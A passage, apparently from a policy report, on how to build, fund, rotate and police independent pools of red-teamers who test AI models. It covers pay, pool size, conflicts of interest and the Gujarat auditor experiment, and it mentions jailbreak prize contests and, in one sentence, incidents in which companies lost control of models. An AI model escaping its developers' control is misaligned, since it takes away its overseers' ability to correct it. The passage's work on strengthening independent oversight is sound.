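Public events show that rushing this step can overwhelm participants. A participant at Greenwood, who chose the name Whistledown, said that most people in the room were at "level zero to level one" and that the event gave them more than they could absorb. Beginners need to start with simple exercises, and may do better alongside someone who knows how models break. Training should concentrate on tools and record-keeping, because teaching everyone the same attacks will lead even a carefully varied pool to search in the same places.

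### Pay, harm to testers and early access

Feffer and colleagues found that organisers usually published what they paid crowdworkers but not what they paid experts, which makes it hard to say what a fair rate is. According to Singh and colleagues, crowdworkers in poorer countries often earn much less per task than those elsewhere. Pravin called this a human rights issue. Low pay per task also damages the results because it encourages people to hurry, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. Paying by the hour removes much of that pressure, and the pay should also cover training and writing up findings.

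Short contracts suit some people better than others. Emma, an academic who had tested models for several companies, saw the work as a way to learn. She also pointed out that she had a salary, whereas people who depend on these contracts get temporary work without benefits.

Prizes have a similar drawback. The 2025 biology contest offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions with several prompts, and the top reward has since risen to $50,000. These sums attract talented attackers, but someone who spends three weeks failing may get nothing, and people who need a reliable income can't take that risk. Failed attempts are also useful evidence if someone records them.

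The work can be distressing because testers have to think like abusers and then read or look at what the model produces. Ahmad and colleagues warn of psychological harm and lower productivity, and say the danger is greatest for members of marginalised groups. This is a serious problem for a pool that recruits such people for their cultural expertise, since the people best able to recognise a slur are often those it targets.

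Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Consent means little unless testers know what sort of material they will see before they accept, and can refuse a topic without losing their place in the pool. Automated tools can do some of the reading. Consent should also cover the use of testers' own data. Zuri, a student who took part at DEF CON, worried that participants might be giving away personal information without realising it, and suspected that companies valued that information more than the feedback.

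Testers can also gain more than their fee. People who see a model before its release may get a head start in their research or business, which Ahmad and colleagues call "picking early winners." Ruth, for instance, might learn in spring that an unreleased model is good at designing experiments, and have a service built on it ready to sell on launch day. Having been a tester is also a useful credential. ControlPlane, a security firm, advertises that one of its staff tested four OpenAI models and products. This isn't improper, and testers deserve public credit, but it gives them another reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

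Ahmad and colleagues say that the problem needs attention but don't propose a solution. An organiser could forbid members from using what they learn in their own products or papers until the model is public, share the most sought-after tests among more people, and have members list these advantages in their declarations of interests.

### How many people the pool needs

A pool has to be much larger than any one team, because some members will have ties to the developer under test. Suppose a test covers eight domains and needs two experts without a disqualifying tie in each. If the pool has six experts per domain and 40% of experts have such a tie, an average of 3.6 per domain will be eligible, but some domains could still have fewer than two.

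The average is misleading, because the test needs two people in every domain. If each expert's ties are independent of everyone else's, the chance that exactly *k* of the six are eligible follows the binomial formula:

P(*k*) = C(6, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁶⁻ᵏ

Here C(6, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from six. The chance of having at least two is the sum of P(2), P(3), P(4), P(5) and P(6). It is quicker to subtract the two bad cases, nobody eligible and only one person eligible, from 1:

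1 − 0.4⁶ − (6 × 0.6 × 0.4⁵) = 1 − 0.0041 − 0.0369 = 0.959

So the organiser has a 96% chance of filling any one domain. The chance of filling all eight is 0.959⁸, or about 72%. With 48 experts on the books, more than one test in four would still start with a gap. A few more people per domain make a large difference:

| Experts per domain | Size of pool | Chance of filling one domain | Chance of filling all eight |
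|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 48 | 95.9% | 72% |
| 7 | 56 | 98.1% | 86% |
| 8 | 64 | 99.1% | 93% |
| 9 | 72 | 99.6% | 97% |
| 10 | 80 | 99.8% | 99% |

These figures apply only if every eligible expert is free that month. If a quarter of them are busy, the chance for a pool of 72 drops from 97% to 73%.

The assumption that ties are independent is even less safe. Experts in a small field often share an employer or a source of funds, so a developer's grant to one laboratory may make all its experts ineligible at once. Suppose that 40% of experts have ties, that the six experts in each domain come from three laboratories, two from each, and that colleagues always share the same ties. The organiser then needs at least one untied laboratory per domain. The chance of having one is 1 − 0.4³, or 94%, in a single domain, but only 59% in all eight. If the six experts come from only two laboratories, three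 from each, the chance for all eight domains falls to 25%.

Ties also vary by developer. A company with a large grants programme might have ties to half the experts in every domain, which would cut the original 72% to 40% even if those ties were independent. The organiser should size the pool for the developer with the most ties, and check who employs and funds the first six virologists before adding a seventh.

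## Deciding who appoints and pays the testers

Once the pool of testers is large enough, someone has to choose and pay a team for each test. Usually the developer does both. The alternatives give one or both jobs to someone else, and the easiest way to compare them is to ask who could penalize a tester for an unwelcome finding.

| Model | Who picks the testers | Who can punish an unwelcome finding | How |
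|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | The developer | The developer | Hires someone else next time, or closes the tester's account |
| Developer pays, independent body approves | The developer proposes, the body accepts or refuses | The developer, and to a lesser extent the body | The developer stops proposing that tester; the body refuses approval |
| Developers pay into a common fund | The fund | The fund's managers, and the developers | The managers stop assigning work; the developers cut contributions or access |
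| Government tests or pays | A public agency | Politicians, and the developer where access is voluntary | Politicians cut the agency's budget or replace its head; the developer withholds its next model |
| Philanthropy pays | The testing organisation, often with its donors' agreement | Donors, and the developer | Donors refuse the next grant; the developer withholds access |

The developer appears in every row because it normally decides who may use an unreleased model. Only the law can take that power away, as the EU's AI Act does by letting the Commission demand access. If an organiser changes only who pays the testers, the developer can no longer threaten to withhold their pay, but it can still threaten to deny them access.

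### When the developer chooses and pays

Contracts for outside testing are rarely public, but OpenAI has published its policy on payment. It offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though some decline because of their organisation's principles. OpenAI promises never to make payment depend on a test's results, but assessors still have a motive to please the company because the promise doesn't cover whether they get another contract.

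Suppose Ruth Adler's client pays her consultancy $200,000 for a yearly test and could renew the contract up to four times. It renews with probability 0.9 after a favourable report and 0.5 after an adverse one. If it ever fails to renew, the work ends for good. With favourable reports every year, Ruth's chance of still having the contract is 0.9 in the first further year, 0.9² in the second, and so on. Her expected income from renewals is:

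$200,000 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) = $200,000 × 3.0951 = $619,020

With adverse reports every year, it is:

$200,000 × (0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴) = $200,000 × 0.9375 = $187,500

The difference is about $430,000, more than two years' fees, even though the client pays every invoice in full. A single adverse report followed by favourable ones would lower only the first renewal probability, but it would still reduce her expected income by about $275,000.

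These probabilities are invented, and the real gap may be narrower. If adverse reports lowered the chance of renewal only to 0.8, always writing them would cost Ruth about $147,000 over the four years. A client might decline to renew without being vindictive. A bad report can delay a launch and use up the money for next year's test, or the company's engineers may sincerely believe that Ruth exaggerated.

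Concern for reputation pushes testers the other way, since a firm that hides a flaw may lose its other clients if the flaw is discovered. Suppose exposure would cost a firm $2 million in other work. Softening one report to protect $275,000 would then pay only if the chance of exposure were below about 14%. Concern for reputation does little to restrain Ruth, because she has little other work to lose and her client decides what she may publish.

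Financial auditors also work for the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues note that the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm was checking work it had helped design. After Enron collapsed, US law restricted the consulting that auditors could do for companies they audit, but auditors still depend on those companies for fees. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research in which such incentives systematically biased financial auditors' findings in management's favour.

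Brundage and colleagues devote an appendix to the risks of having companies pay their own auditors, and the alternatives. They want urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on those companies, along with standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

In September 2026, Anthropic engaged Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, where they will red-team its models and test its safeguards. Each side expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources and that neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code,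 Anthropic's programming tool, so a dispute would put more than the testing fee at risk for both companies.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who appoints and pays auditors comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India. Many industrial plants there must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year, and the plants traditionally chose and paid the auditor themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

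Their experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of these for the new system and left the others under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
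- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and took the same readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the re-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report that a plant complied when it did not.

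Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't be the only reason for the improvement.

Plants in the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

The experiment's main limitation is that it tested the changes together, so it cannot show what random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone. An organiser who adopts only one of them can't count on a similar result.

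### How far the results carry over to AI

Ruth is in much the same position as a Gujarat auditor under the old system, because her client picks her, pays her and can replace her. The experiment gives good reason to think that ending this arrangement would make reports more honest, but it offers less guidance on how to end it in red-teaming.

The re-checks are the hardest part to copy in red-teaming. Two competent teams who measure the dust in a chimney's smoke on the same day should get similar numbers, but two competent red teams may not get the same result. If one team breaks the safeguards, the weakness is real even if a second team fails to break them. If the first team finds nothing and the second breaks through, the first may have been lazy, dishonest or just unlucky.

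An organiser can still check some of the testers' work. A second team can repeat the reported attacks and read the logs to see how many hours the first team spent and what it tried. Another expert can rate the severity of each finding without seeing the original rating, which would test whether Ruth called a serious problem "moderate". The organiser could also ask the developer to hide a known weakness in the test version and see which teams report it. Missing one planted weakness would prove little, but a team that missed most of them over several tests would need to explain why.

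Random assignment works best when many auditors can do the same job. A Gujarat auditor could measure emissions at many kinds of plant, but a virologist can't replace an expert on election fraud. If three virologists are eligible, choosing one at random still prevents the developer from picking the friendliest, but random assignment isn't possible if only one is eligible.

In the experiment, a regulator could also penalise plants on the basis of accurate readings, which gave them a reason to clean up. An accurate red-team report will change a developer's behaviour only if the public or someone with power over the release reads it.

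The benefit in AI would probably be smaller, because the old system in Gujarat was largely corrupt and there is no sign that AI testers falsify results on that scale. Testers are more likely to soften a severity rating, leave an awkward line of attack unexplored, or keep a report within a comfortable scope. Re-checks would catch only some of these problems.

### When an independent body approves the choice

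Anthropic uses a version of the second model for outside reviews of its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months to explain how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Outside reviewers see a nearly complete copy of the report and publish a commentary on its reasoning. They don't have to attack a model, but a red-team organiser could use the same appointment rules.

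Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets three conditions for reviewers. They need significant experience of testing AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, including knowledge of how such tests can mislead. They must have reasons to be candid, so their revenue, reputation and success should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They must also have no conflicts of interest, which means at a minimum that the reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in their reporting chain have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic.

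Anthropic selects the reviewers and consults its board, but it also needs approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its managers and investors and holding no equity in the company.

The Trust gained this power on 29 April 2026 with version 3.2 of the policy, according to Anthropic's (2026) changelog. The same version allowed the Trust to request an external review. Later changes have left both powers in place. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

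The power to request a review matters because the policy requires one only when two conditions are met. First, Anthropic must have concluded that a model in the report is "highly capable", meaning that the model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI is dramatically speeding up its own progress. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a very high bar. Second, the company must have cut so much from the public version that readers could not judge the report's conclusions. The Trust can now ask for a review when neither condition applies, though that review may stay private.

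In May, METR (2026) published its review of the February report's section on the automation of research. It released an original and an updated version and explained the differences, so that readers could see what had changed when Anthropic revised its text. METR doesn't accept money from AI companies, so its candour is easier to believe than a paid reviewer's.

The arrangement has weaknesses that an organiser should avoid copying. The Trust can only approve or reject candidates whom Anthropic proposes. Anthropic might leave a reviewer who wrote a harsh commentary off its next list, and the Trust couldn't add them back. An approving body would be stronger if it chose from the whole pool and the developer could object only for stated reasons, such as an undeclared conflict of interest.

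The word "entirely" also leaves a large loophole. A consultancy that earned 95% of its revenue from Anthropic could argue that it didn't depend entirely on AI companies, even though it would have little freedom to criticize Anthropic. A numerical limit on the share of revenue from AI companies would be clearer. Finally, the policy has no rule on who pays the reviewers, so the Trust could approve a reviewer whom Anthropic pays directly.

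### When developers pay into a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie go further and propose an AI Assessment Fund that would both select and pay the assessors. German boiler inspections inspired their proposal. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than twenty businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. That association became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies.

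Each leading AI company would pay perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie estimated this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, based on yearly spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. The Frontier Model Forum could bring the companies together and provide the initial money, which donors could add to. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would set entry requirements for assessors, such as a record in red-teaming and good security, and approve testing methods. It would also rotate assessors and give them a protected channel for reporting interference.

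This arrangement could remove the whole $430,000 gap in Ruth's sums. Suppose the fund chose each year's team by lot from four equally qualified teams. Ruth would have a 25% chance of the work each year and an expected income of $200,000 over four years, whatever her reports said. But that is far less than the $619,000 she could expect as a consistently agreeable tester, so good testers may prefer to work for developers directly unless the fund pays them a retainer or has enough tests to keep them busy.

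Cost is the weakest objection to the fund. Ten million dollars would buy fifty tests at Ruth's rate, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that the proposed contributions are similar to the audit fees that large American companies already pay. Dividing the cost is harder. A developer that rents its computing power has little capital spending, so it might pay almost nothing while a rival with its own data centres paid tens of millions. The fund could avoid this by counting rented computing power as well. A developer that refused to join would pay nothing unless a law required it to.

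Capture is a more serious risk. A fund protects testers from one angry company, but the companies may all prefer gentle methods. They could press for these through the list of approved tests or by threatening to withhold next year's contributions. An industry body that supplied the first money would be well placed to influence the fund's rules and choice of managers. Koivula and Tlaie's independent administrator would help, especially if companies had no vote on assessors and committed their money for several years. They also think the non-profit structure could reduce the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool resources.

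Delays in appointing testers could ruin the scheme, a risk Koivula and Tlaie don't discuss. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessors seldom get more than a few weeks, and often only days. If a committee needed a month to choose a team, the developer would release the model first. The fund would have to vet people, agree on fees and sign contracts well before any test, then draw the team within a day or two of the developer's request. It should avoid publishing a rota, because a company that knew months ahead who would test its model would have time to offer that person a job.

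### When governments or donors pay

A government agency can pay its testers regardless of what they find, and the law can give it access that no private tester has. Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued for legislation on testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Such a law could stop developers from shutting out testers they disliked, but it would not protect testers from politicians who wanted a national champion to succeed or had a grudge against a particular company. Agencies can also struggle to hire specialists and adapt quickly, which is why Brundage and colleagues don't want to rely on governments alone.

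Testers funded by donors don't need fees from developers. METR is the clearest example, and this independence matters more now that it works inside the companies. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR evaluators have access comparable to an employee's and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists among its requirements for this work that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

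But donors have interests as well. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced the movement of money and staff among AI companies, charities and the twelve research organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. The post describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if a body called "Cleaner Futures" checked BP and Shell while a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded it.

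The Forum's AEF-1 standard covers independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies and cannot stop evaluators from worrying about their access to the next model. The second objection applies whenever access is voluntary, however the evaluators are paid.

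Bak-Coleman's argument is based on how the funding is structured, and Bak-Coleman says it isn't about individual intentions. It includes no example of a donor who changed or suppressed a finding. Putting a charity between the investor and the tester weakens the investor's influence, particularly if the charity doesn't choose individual tests. The more donors the tester could turn to, the weaker that influence is. If two or three foundations fund most of the field, a tester that loses one of them will have trouble replacing the funding.

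Donors could also bias testers towards finding danger. Many of these organisations grew with money from people worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and a team with such donors might fear that a reassuring result would make its work seem less urgent. An organiser should therefore ask which findings would disappoint a team's funders, and consider that alarming results may be biased as well as reassuring ones.

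Koivula and Tlaie say philanthropic funding is unpredictable and too small to support testing on the scale that developers and governments now want.

### Working with one developer's money

Most organisers will have to start without a fund, a law or a generous donor, but they can copy much of the Gujarat system even when one developer supplies all the money. The developer can pay a year's budget in advance into an account that the organiser controls, with no right to take it back after a bad report. The organiser can set the fees, draw each team by lot from the eligible members of the pool, and let the developer object to a tester only in writing and for specified reasons.

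Some of the budget should go to re-checking the testers' work. If the organiser runs five tests a year at $200,000 each, spending $50,000 to re-check one of them raises the cost by 5%. If that test is chosen at random after all five reports are in, no team knows in advance whether its work will be checked.

The developer can still refuse to fund a second year. Every member of the pool shares that risk, so one adverse report no longer puts Ruth at greater risk than her colleagues, but the whole pool may feel some pressure to keep the developer happy. A commitment of three or four years would reduce that pressure. So would a second developer, since neither company could then close the pool by leaving.

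## Renewing the pool and removing members

Funding for several years keeps a pool open, but the members' usefulness changes over that time. By her third test of the same chatbot, Ruth Adler knows how its safeguards work together and can start on the first morning. She has also spent a lot of time socially with its engineers, which could make her less independent. They know her methods too, and may have trained the model to withstand the long, patient conversations she favours. If the organiser never replaces her, it may get much the same test every year, but it loses what she has learned when she goes.

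A tester's expertise goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. A tester's skills last longer, but someone who last broke a model's safeguards two years ago may know only tricks that developers have since blocked.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's scientific panel of independent experts is a useful public example of a pool whose terms are set by law. It advises the AI Office and alerts it to systemic risks. The Commission can appoint panel members to test a model, but the panel isn't a standing red team.

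*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* limits the panel to 60 experts. They must have up-to-date expertise, be independent of every AI provider, and be able to work impartially and diligently. At least four-fifths must come from EU member states, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of these countries. Qualified applicants who are not selected go on a reserve list, which the European Commission can use to replace members who leave early.

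The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of scientific impact, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. The first area lists red-teaming under model evaluation. Applicants also had to declare their interests.

Members serve renewable two-year terms, with no stated limit on the number of renewals. The chair and vice-chair can be renewed only once. The European Commission filled all 60 places, mostly with academics. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members contributed to the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which the companies lost control of models.

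Filling the panel took almost a year. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the call opened on 16 June 2025 and closed on 14 September, and the Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026. Because all 60 started together, their terms will end together in mid-2028. If the next round takes as long, the Commission will have to open it in mid-2027, when the current members have served only half their term. The Commission can renew some members to avoid losing most of the panel's experience at once, but the regulation doesn't require it to.

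### What research on auditors found

Financial regulators have argued for decades about whether to make companies change their auditors. Supporters of compulsory rotation say that an auditor who expects years of fees from a client has a reason to go easy on it, and that a new auditor may notice what the last one missed. Opponents reply that new auditors make mistakes while they learn the client's business.

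Governments have tried several rules for rotating auditors. Italy has required companies to change their audit firm since 1975, while Spain, Greece and the Czech Republic introduced such a rule and soon dropped it. The United States makes the lead and reviewing partners change after five years, but lets the firm stay. The EU now requires a new partner after seven years and a new firm after ten, though member states can allow a firm to stay longer if the company puts the work out to tender. Auditors of large online platforms also have a ten-year limit.

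The evidence on whether mandatory auditor rotation improves audit quality is almost evenly divided. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) covers 128 studies, 92 of which looked at audit quality. Thirty-two of the 92 found that rotation improved quality, 29 found that it reduced quality, and 22 found no substantial difference. The other nine had mixed results.

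The disagreement arises partly because most studies of firm rotation covered countries that had never required it. American researchers, for instance, compared long and short relationships between companies and auditors and found better audits in the long ones. But those relationships lasted because both sides wanted them to, so they are a poor guide to what happens when the law ends one. Studies of countries that required rotation, such as Italy and Brazil, were more favourable to it. But in Indonesia and South Korea, audit quality fell under compulsory rotation and recovered after the governments abolished it.

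Researchers also disagree about whether to change the firm or just the person in charge. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?*, studied 6,103 yearly audit reports on companies in 29 European countries. Each report lists the issues the auditor considered most significant. A new firm changed that list considerably, but only in its first year. A new partner at the same firm hardly changed it.

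Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2021), in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Where companies had to rotate both audit partners and audit firms, audits appeared to improve under a new partner, but changing the firm added no clear benefit. They caution that partner rotation might work only because firm rotation is also mandatory.

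Horton and colleagues measured the quality of companies' reported earnings and how investors responded to them, while Federsel measured whether auditors raised different issues. Federsel's measure is closer to what a red-team organiser needs, since new testers are brought in to find new problems. But a different list of issues isn't necessarily a better one, and neither study involved AI.

This evidence is too weak to justify expelling good testers just because a fixed date has passed, but it does support sending each developer people from a different organisation fairly often. If a team has two experts in each field, one could have tested the developer's previous model, and the other could come from elsewhere and have never tested that company. The newcomer should work alone for the first few days, before reading the earlier reports, or they will probably start by repeating the old attacks.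 After two tests of one developer, a member could stay in the pool but test other companies' products for a while.

### A pool of 48 with staggered terms

Terms still help because they create regular vacancies and set a date when someone has to check each member's skills. For example, a pool might have 48 members, with six experts in each of eight fields, who serve three years and can renew once, for a maximum of six years. If everyone renews and nobody leaves early, the pool needs 48 ÷ 6 = 8 new members a year. Each year, eight people reach the six-year limit and another eight come up for renewal.

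To set up this pattern, the organiser can divide the first 48 members by lot into six groups of eight. One group serves for at most one year, the next for at most two, and so on up to six. Each year's recruits then replace the group that leaves.

The calculation changes when developers hire members away. Suppose a fraction *p* of the pool leaves for a developer each year, whatever their length of service, and the organiser fills the gaps once a year. If *N* people join each year, *N*(1 − *p*) of them remain after one year, *N*(1 − *p*)² after two, and so on. The six yearly groups must add up to 48:

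*N* × [1 + (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)³ + (1 − *p*)⁴ + (1 − *p*)⁵] = 48

With *p* = 0.2, the sum in brackets is 3.69, so *N* is 48 ÷ 3.69, or 13.

| Members hired away each year | New members needed each year | Members in their second term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 24 |
| 10% | 10.2 | 20 |
| 20% | 13.0 | 16 |
| 30% | 16.3 | 12 |

At 20%, the organiser has to recruit and train about 60% more people than planned, and the number of experienced members falls by a third. A recruitment round as slow as the EU's would make this worse, because the pool would lose about nine people before the round ended. A reserve list of vetted applicants would fill most of those gaps quickly. The organiser needs to check the list every year, because developers will be hiring from it too.

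The organiser should reassess members after three years before renewing them. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that outsiders can't tell from impressive LinkedIn profiles whether people have ever done this work. The organiser can repeat the entry trial with a current model and ask for an updated declaration of interests. If one in four members fails or declines to continue, the pool needs about nine recruits a year instead of eight, even if no one else leaves.

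The AI Office may eventually supply a common standard for such checks. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop where the Office presented a proposal, still subject to change, for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence.

A renewal decision also gives the organiser power over members. If Ruth needs someone's approval to stay on, she has a reason to avoid upsetting that person, as she did with the client who renewed her contract each year. A single six-year term would remove this pressure but would also keep weak testers in the pool for six years. A reasonable compromise is to renew every member who passes the skills check and still meets the entry rules, and to require written reasons for any refusal. Developers should have no vote on renewals.

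### Grounds and procedure for removal

Some members will have to leave before their term ends. The EU regulation allows the Commission to dismiss panel members who lose their independence or break confidentiality. The European Commission's call for applications adds a much vaguer ground, being "no longer capable of contributing effectively to the group's deliberations", which could cover almost anyone who is difficult to work with. The regulation's membership rules do not provide for a hearing or appeal, although general EU law may offer dismissed experts some protection.

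An independent pool needs narrower grounds, which members should see before they join:

- taking a job with a developer, or hiding a financial or personal tie;
- leaking confidential material, or using a discovered attack to cause harm;
- inventing or deliberately suppressing a finding;
- repeatedly missing deadlines or ignoring requests, after a written warning.

The rules should also state that a member can never be removed for reporting a serious weakness, disagreeing with the developer about its severity, or finding an attack that a second team can't reproduce. AI models can answer the same prompt differently on different days, so the logs of the original attack are better evidence than a failed attempt to repeat it.

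The removal procedure can be short. The organiser tells the member in writing which rule they may have broken and what the evidence is, and gives them two weeks to reply. Three people with no ties to the developer concerned then decide, and the member can appeal once to someone outside the pool. If there is a risk of a leak, the organiser can suspend access immediately, but the suspension should expire unless the three confirm it within days. Each year the organiser should publish how many members it removed and why.

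Removals proposed soon after an adverse finding need their own rule. If a tester reports a serious flaw in March and the organiser proposes to remove her in May, the case should go straight to an outside reviewer, who asks whether the organiser would have acted without the report. Banning all removals for a year after an adverse finding would be simpler, but a careless tester could then gain protection by filing an alarming report.

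### Members who are never invited

An organiser that wants to punish Ruth can keep her on the list but stop offering her work. The rules of the EU panel would allow something similar. The Commission, after consulting the chair, chooses who works on each task, and members earn fees only for tasks they are assigned. Members can still prepare alerts on their own initiative, so the Commission can't entirely exclude them from the work. The Commission also has less reason than the company under examination to resent a harsh finding.

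Ruth would struggle to prove that anyone had dropped her. Suppose six virologists are eligible for every test and each test draws two of them by lot. Her chance of missing any one test is two-thirds. With five tests a year, her chance of missing all of them through bad luck alone is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%. That chance falls below 2% only after two years, and by then she may have found other work.

The organiser should record every draw, including who was eligible and why anyone was passed over, and let members see their own entries. An outside reviewer can then compare how often members worked in the year before and the year after they wrote an adverse report. If there are few tests, this comparison will reveal only blatant retaliation, so the draw matters more than this check.

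Developers can also retaliate by closing a tester's account or threatening to sue. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors usually have far less money than developers and may sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems. They suggest that companies publicly promise not to retaliate against researchers who find weaknesses. A pool can require that promise before supplying testers, and set aside money for legal advice. If a developer bars a member without a valid reason, the organiser should refuse to send a substitute, so that the developer can't use the ban to get a friendlier tester.

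### Signs of a stale pool

The easiest sign to measure is that the same few names appear in every report. Suppose ten tests used 16 people each, for a total of 160 places. Divided evenly among a pool of 48, that would be about three places per member. If ten people filled half of the places, they averaged eight tests each, and the other 38 members averaged about two.

Organisers tend to reuse the same testers because they are quick to brief and unlikely to disappoint. According to Fathom, large companies that want an AI system evaluated also call "one of the handful of recognized names". The field of leading experts is small too. Seven of the EU panel's 60 members, including Miles Brundage and Yoshua Bengio, also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for a broad pool over a small set of repeat auditors.

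Repeated methods are harder to judge, because testers have to repeat some attacks to compare a new model with the previous one. Repetition becomes a problem when it takes up the whole test, particularly if the developer has seen the attacks before. An organiser could reserve a third of the testing time for attacks that nobody in the pool has tried, and check the logs to see whether the team used it that way.

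The pool may stop reporting new kinds of weakness, perhaps because the safeguards have improved or because the testers have run out of ideas. The reports alone won't show which. To check, the organiser can hire a few capable people from outside the pool, give them the same version of the model for the same time, and keep the earlier reports from them. If they quickly find a new kind of weakness, the pool needs new members sooner than its terms provide. If they also find nothing new, the safeguards may really have improved.

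## Declaring and handling commercial ties

Even a carefully renewed pool will contain people with ties to the developers they test. Ruth Adler's tie is obvious, because one company supplies most of her income. Other ties are harder to spot. A colleague may still own shares from an old job, or have a husband who works on the model. Before drawing a team, the organiser has to learn of these ties and should decide what each kind will mean for the tester.

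Fathom reports that the field has no shared definition of independence or of a conflict of interest, so readers of an evaluation have to rely on the evaluator's reputation. In the same report, Rumman Chowdhury says it is "nearly impossible" for now to be a purely independent evaluator.

### Which ties matter

| Tie | Example | How it could bias the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Ruth earns most of her income from the developer | A harsh report may cost her the next contract |
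| Free model credits | A laboratory runs its research on tokens that the developer gives it | Losing them would stop the research |
| Equity | A former engineer still holds the developer's shares | A damaging finding could lower their value |
| Past employment | A tester left the developer's safety team in March and joins a test in June | She may be judging her friends' work, or her own |
| Expected employment | A tester is waiting to hear about a job at the developer | The people who read his report may decide whether he gets it |
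| Consulting on the safeguards | The firm that designed a virus filter is also testing it | A successful attack would expose its own mistake |
| Work for a competitor | A tester also advises a rival developer | The rival gains from a bad result |
| Shared funders | A foundation supports the tester, and its founder owns part of the developer | The tester may not want to upset the founder |
| Family | A tester's husband manages the product's launch | A delay could cost the household his bonus |

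When a tester owns shares in a developer, the conflict of interest depends on the size and directness of the holding. Suppose a tester holds $400,000 of a developer's shares and finds a flaw that would lower the company's value by 2% if reported. Reporting it would cost her $8,000. If a colleague has $200,000 in an index fund with 5% of its assets in the same developer, the same report would cost him $200. Brundage and colleagues call the first holding direct and the second indirect, and note that many experts on the most capable models own shares in the companies that make them.

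Free credits are harder to judge. A tester needs tokens to attack a model, so accepting them for that purpose is not in itself improper. But METR says it also uses its free tokens for research and engineering. Credits used that way cover costs that an evaluator would otherwise have to pay.

A tester who advises a competitor has a reason to exaggerate a system's flaws rather than overlook them, and could also carry secrets from one company to another. Ties to governments matter too. METR gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, which supervises the developers METR evaluates. METR discloses this contract, which is no reason to distrust its work, but a declaration covering only ties to companies would omit it.

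### The FrontierMath case

The best-known dispute over an undisclosed tie concerns FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that the research group Epoch AI released in November 2024. Its problems were new and unpublished, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. Leading models solved less than 2% of them, but in December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved slightly more than 25%.

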